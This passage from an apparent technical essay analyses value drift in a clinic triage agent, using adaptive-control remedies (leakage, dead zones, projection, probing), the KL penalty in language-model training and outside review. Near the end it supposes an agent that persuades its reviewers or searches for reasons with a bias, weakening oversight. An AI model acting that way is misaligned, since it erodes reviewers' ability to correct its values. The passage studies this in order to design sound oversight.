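A standard deviation of 0.50 means that every copy of the agent has ended at 0 or 1. Any positive pull prevents permanent capture, because it keeps moving the weight back even when one value wins every case. But if k is smaller than about s² (0.0025 here), the weight still spends most of its time near the extremes. A pull of 0.01 steadies the weight about as well as deciding a fifth of all contested cases by a fair coin flip, without making any patient's place depend on one.

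The agent needs a stronger pull if its response function amplifies small leads. Suppose w* = 0.5 is a fixed point where f has slope m. Close to it, f(w) − w is about (m − 1)(w − 0.5), so the average change in the weight is

[s(m − 1) − k] × (w − 0.5)

The weight returns to 0.5 only if the bracket is negative, which requires k > s(m − 1). For an agent that follows the majority of three precedents, m is 1.5, so with s = 0.05 the pull k must exceed 0.025. A weaker pull makes lock-in less extreme but does not prevent it. With k = 0.02, for example, the weight hovers around 0.28 or 0.72, depending on chance.

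### Leakage

Engineers call this kind of pull leakage. Its best-known form in adaptive control is the sigma-modification, which Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced in the 1980s:

rate of change of θ = usual update − σ(θ − θ_ref)

Here θ is the controller's setting, θ_ref is the reference (often zero), and σ is the strength of the pull. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform*, a 2026 paper on steering thrust, proves that its controller's settings stay bounded for any positive σ. That guarantee adds nothing for a value weight, which is already limited to the range from 0 to 1. The director needs to know how widely the weight will vary within that range.

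Leakage biases what the agent learns from good evidence. Suppose outside measurements show that the right weight on urgency is 0.7, and the agent updates towards them with s = 0.05 while a pull of k = 0.01 draws it towards 0.5. Its weight settles around

(0.05 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.5) / 0.06 = 0.67

With k = 0.1, it settles around 0.57. The designer can't calculate this bias in advance without knowing the right answer. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) makes the same criticism of the sigma-modification, and adds that the method's estimates aren't reliable guides to the true values.

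Leakage can also cause the bursts it was meant to prevent. Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that the forgetting it introduces can be enough to produce them. To see how this could happen, suppose the clinic's waiting list is unstable, so that any excess grows by 10% a week unless the controller acts:

next excess = (1.1 − θ) × excess

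Setting θ to 1 removes nearly all the excess. But once the list is steady, there are hardly any errors to keep θ at 1, and leakage pulls it towards zero. When θ falls below 0.1, the next small excess starts to grow. The large errors that follow make the controller raise θ again, the list steadies, and the cycle repeats. Making leakage pull θ towards 1 instead of zero would avoid this, but the designer would have to know that 1 was safe. Rey, Johnson and Dasgupta (1989), in *On tuning leakage for performance-robust adaptive control*, concluded that, when the data lack variety, designers must choose the strength of leakage to suit a system and environment they don't fully know.

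A variant called the e-modification makes the pull proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as performance improves. This would work badly for an agent that learns only from its own verdicts, because the pull would almost vanish just as one value was taking over. The agent's "error" is c − w, and with f(w) = w its average size is 2w(1 − w), which is 0.5 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.02 when the weight is 0.99.

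Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, proposed a more selective remedy, which applies leakage only where the data are uninformative:

new θ = θ + P(usual update) + rP⊥(θ_ref − θ)

P keeps the part of a change that the data can inform, P⊥ keeps the rest, and r is the strength of the pull. In one simulation, the data could determine the ratio b/(1 + a) but not a and b separately. Without leakage, the estimates quickly reached the right ratio and then drifted among the many pairs that shared it, while with directional leakage they settled at one such pair. *Unbiased and stable leakage-based adaptive filters* (Nascimento and Sayed, 1999) describes another method that stops drift without the usual bias.

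Directional leakage would suit an agent that has good outcome data about some of its values and none about others. The basic clinic agent's verdicts provide no independent evidence about the right weight, so under this method P would be zero and the agent would stop learning from them.

The simplest version for written values is to restore the original text at intervals, as the coding-agent experiment did before each session when it held values fixed. If the clinic agent starts each day at 0.5 and decides ten contested cases, its weight ends the day with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a weekly reset, the standard deviation rises to 0.20 by the end of the week.

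### Dead zones

A controller with a dead zone updates its settings only when the error is large enough to be more than noise:

rate of change of θ = usual update if |e| > threshold, otherwise 0

The clinic agent can't apply a threshold to single decisions, because at a weight of 0.5 every decision differs from the weight by exactly 0.5, so the threshold would admit all of them or none. It could instead compare its weight with the share of urgency verdicts in a batch. In 100 cases with f(w) = 0.5, this share has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the agent might ignore any share from 40% to 60%. Chance alone would then trigger an update in about 3.5% of batches. These are the largest updates, so random drift would still proceed at roughly a fifth of its former speed.

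However, the agent also ignores small but real differences. If outside reviewers favoured urgency in 55% of cases, most batches of 100 would leave the agent's weight at 0.5. Batches of 1,000 would narrow the band to about 47–53%, but each would take more than three months at ten cases a day. Hovd and Bitmead note the same loss of accuracy in controllers.

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports tests on a simulated transport aircraft in which three such protections worsened performance when the controller's settings weren't drifting. A dead zone raised the average error in pitch rate by 66%, the sigma-modification by 60%, and the e-modification by 19%. With a larger neural network, the settings did drift, and all three methods stopped the drift and improved performance.

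### Projection

Projection confines a setting to an allowed range. For the clinic agent, the rule is

new weight = w + s(c − w), cut off at w_min and w_max

The director could set a minimum weight of 0.2 for each value, so that w stays between 0.2 and 0.8. A patient whose lead in waiting time is more than four times the other patient's lead in urgency would then go first, however much the agent had come to favour urgency.

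Projection keeps the weight within a range but doesn't determine where in that range it should be. With f(w) = w and a small fixed step, the weight wanders across the whole range and spends about 39% of its time within 0.1 of a limit. If the agent follows the majority of three precedents, the weight moves to one limit and tends to stay there, so chance early on still determines which value dominates.

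The range can also exclude the right answer, and widening it to avoid this reduces the protection it offers. *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei and French, 2004) compares projection with dead zones when the size of the disturbance is known, and finds that dead zones perform better if the designers' assumptions about the unknown settings are conservative enough. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows how to add either protection to the same controller.

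### Deliberate probing

Leakage, dead zones and projection limit what an agent does with poor data, whereas probing improves the data. In the earlier waiting-list example, the controller used u = −0.3y and could never tell the true effect of a referral, b = 1, from the false estimate, b = 0.2. Suppose it adds a small random change v that it chooses itself:

u = −0.3y + v

The list's response to v now reveals b. If the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 0.5 for v, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 after 100 weeks, small enough to reject the false value. But the probing raises the controller's cost by 37% while it lasts. If the controller then switches to the best rule, it recovers that extra cost in about another 150 weeks.

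A value agent can probe with hypothetical cases instead of real ones, so that no patient is put at risk. The cases have to test the neglected value. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on urgency learns little from cases that nearly any weight would decide the same way. It should ask a reviewer about cases with break-even weights between its own weight and the alternatives. If the reviewer applies a single consistent weight, each answer can halve the range in which that weight lies, and five answers can narrow it to about 0.03. Real reviewers are less consistent, which is one reason to ask more questions.

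Testing the trade-off between two values gives no information about the weight of a third. Cao and colleagues show that several estimators can pool what they learn if each has informative data about a different part of the problem. Clinics with different patients could pool reviewers' verdicts in this way, but pooling their agents' own verdicts would only combine the agents' habits.

### The reference-model penalty in language-model training

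Developers often use a similar anchor when they train language models with rewards. The training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adaptive control has a close counterpart to this penalty. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that correction terms like leakage are equivalent to adding a penalty on the settings to the quantity the controller minimises. Likewise, the clinic agent's pull is the step that reduces the penalty (k/2)(w − w*)².

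For two possible answers, full optimisation gives

new odds = reference odds × e^(difference in reward/β)

The penalty's effect depends heavily on whether the reference model stays fixed. In the earlier majority-vote example, each round measured the penalty from the latest model, so the leading answer kept gaining. If every round measured it from the original model instead, with the same reward, that answer would rise from 40% to 57% and stay there.

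Lock-in can still happen with a fixed reference if the reward amplifies the model's own lead. Suppose the reference is split evenly between two answers, and the reward for each is the chance that it matches a separate majority vote. The even split is stable only if β is more than half the slope of the voting curve. β must therefore be above 0.75 for votes of three answers and above 3.2 for votes of 63. As with k and s(m − 1), stronger amplification requires a stronger anchor.

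The penalty also applies to answers, not directly to value weights. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is a contested case, and the model goes from favouring urgency 50% of the time to 95%. This adds only about 0.0005 to the average divergence, less than a shift from 50% to 52% on every prompt would add. So the penalty, like replay, can allow a large change in how the model resolves conflicts.

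### The objection from moral learning

All these anchors depend on a good reference. If the director set w* badly, the pull toward it resists improvement as strongly as it resists drift. The same is true of a reference model with bad values, and of protected minimum weights for values that should have none.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that training AI systems on present-day human preferences passes on the moral blind spots of the people who supply them, and that widely used systems could then entrench those blind spots in society. Their example of a change that such systems might prevent is the abolition of slavery. An agent anchored to values written in a society that accepted slavery would have treated abolition as a departure to correct.

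"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" proposes that AI systems learn how human values change over time. Its tests use language models trained on historical texts from 1221 to 2022, with separate models for each century standing in for people of that period. One test has an algorithm keep up with changing values, another has it predict later ones, and a third simulates a loop in which people and an AI system influence each other.

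They argue that following current values closely isn't enough, because it tends to reinforce the status quo. But their measure of progress gives more credit for resembling later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. If a society came to care less about people who wait, an algorithm would score higher for anticipating the change, whether or not anyone had a good reason for it.

A tempting compromise is to let the reference slowly follow the agent's weight. With f(w) = w, this only delays the problem. Suppose the reference closes a fraction h of its gap to the weight at each decision, while the weight closes a fraction k of its gap to the reference. The combination

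(hw + kw*) / (h + k)

then has no average trend, but each decision still moves it at random. Its effective step size is sh/(h + k). If h is one ninth of k, the effective step is a tenth of s, and the eventual takeover by one value takes about a hundred times as long.

### Admitting reasons but not repetition

A better reply to the objection is that an agent can resist its own habits without resisting all change. Under this proposal, the weight w and the reference change only in response to a new consideration about how the values compare or a judgment from someone outside the loop. Routine verdicts for urgency would therefore change neither, however many there were. The evidence that long waits lead people to give up on treatment could change w after one case.

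Outside review works because it breaks the link between the current weight and the next update. Suppose reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, and the agent uses the reviewers' verdicts as c. The chance that they favour urgency doesn't depend on w, so the response function is flat, as it was after the correction to the policing data. If they favour each value half the time and s = 0.05, the weight settles around 0.5 from any starting point, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the reviewers change their minds for good reasons, the weight shifts to match their new verdicts.

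The arrangement fails gradually if reviewers defer to the agent. Suppose they see its verdict first and simply accept it in 90% of cases. The slope of the response function rises from 0 to 0.9, and the standard deviation of the weight rises to about 0.23. A gap that would have halved after 14 reviewed cases now takes about 140 to halve. An agent that persuades its reviewers over time could have the same effect even if they never saw its verdicts on the sampled cases.

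Requiring reasons has a similar weakness if the agent's search for them is biased. If its chance of finding an argument for urgency equals its current weight on urgency, and each argument moves the weight by the same amount, then f(w) = w and the weight drifts again, this time through well-argued updates. Someone outside the agent would have to check its search for this bias.

Someone must also judge which reasons are good. If the agent does this with its current weights, it may reject the arguments that would correct them. If reviewers do it, their values become the anchor, and their blind spots can persist much as the director's did. Reviewers who disagree with one another would expose some errors, but not errors they all share. *ProgressGym* mentions using AI to help with moral philosophy. This could bring in arguments the reviewers hadn't considered, but people would still need a way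 to assess them.

Some moral learning may also happen before anyone can explain it. A clinician who has seen many patients deteriorate on a waiting list may start giving waiting time more weight long before they can say why. In a decision log, that change would look much like drift. A rule that requires an explicit reason would block the change, unless an outside reviewer had independently reached the same view.
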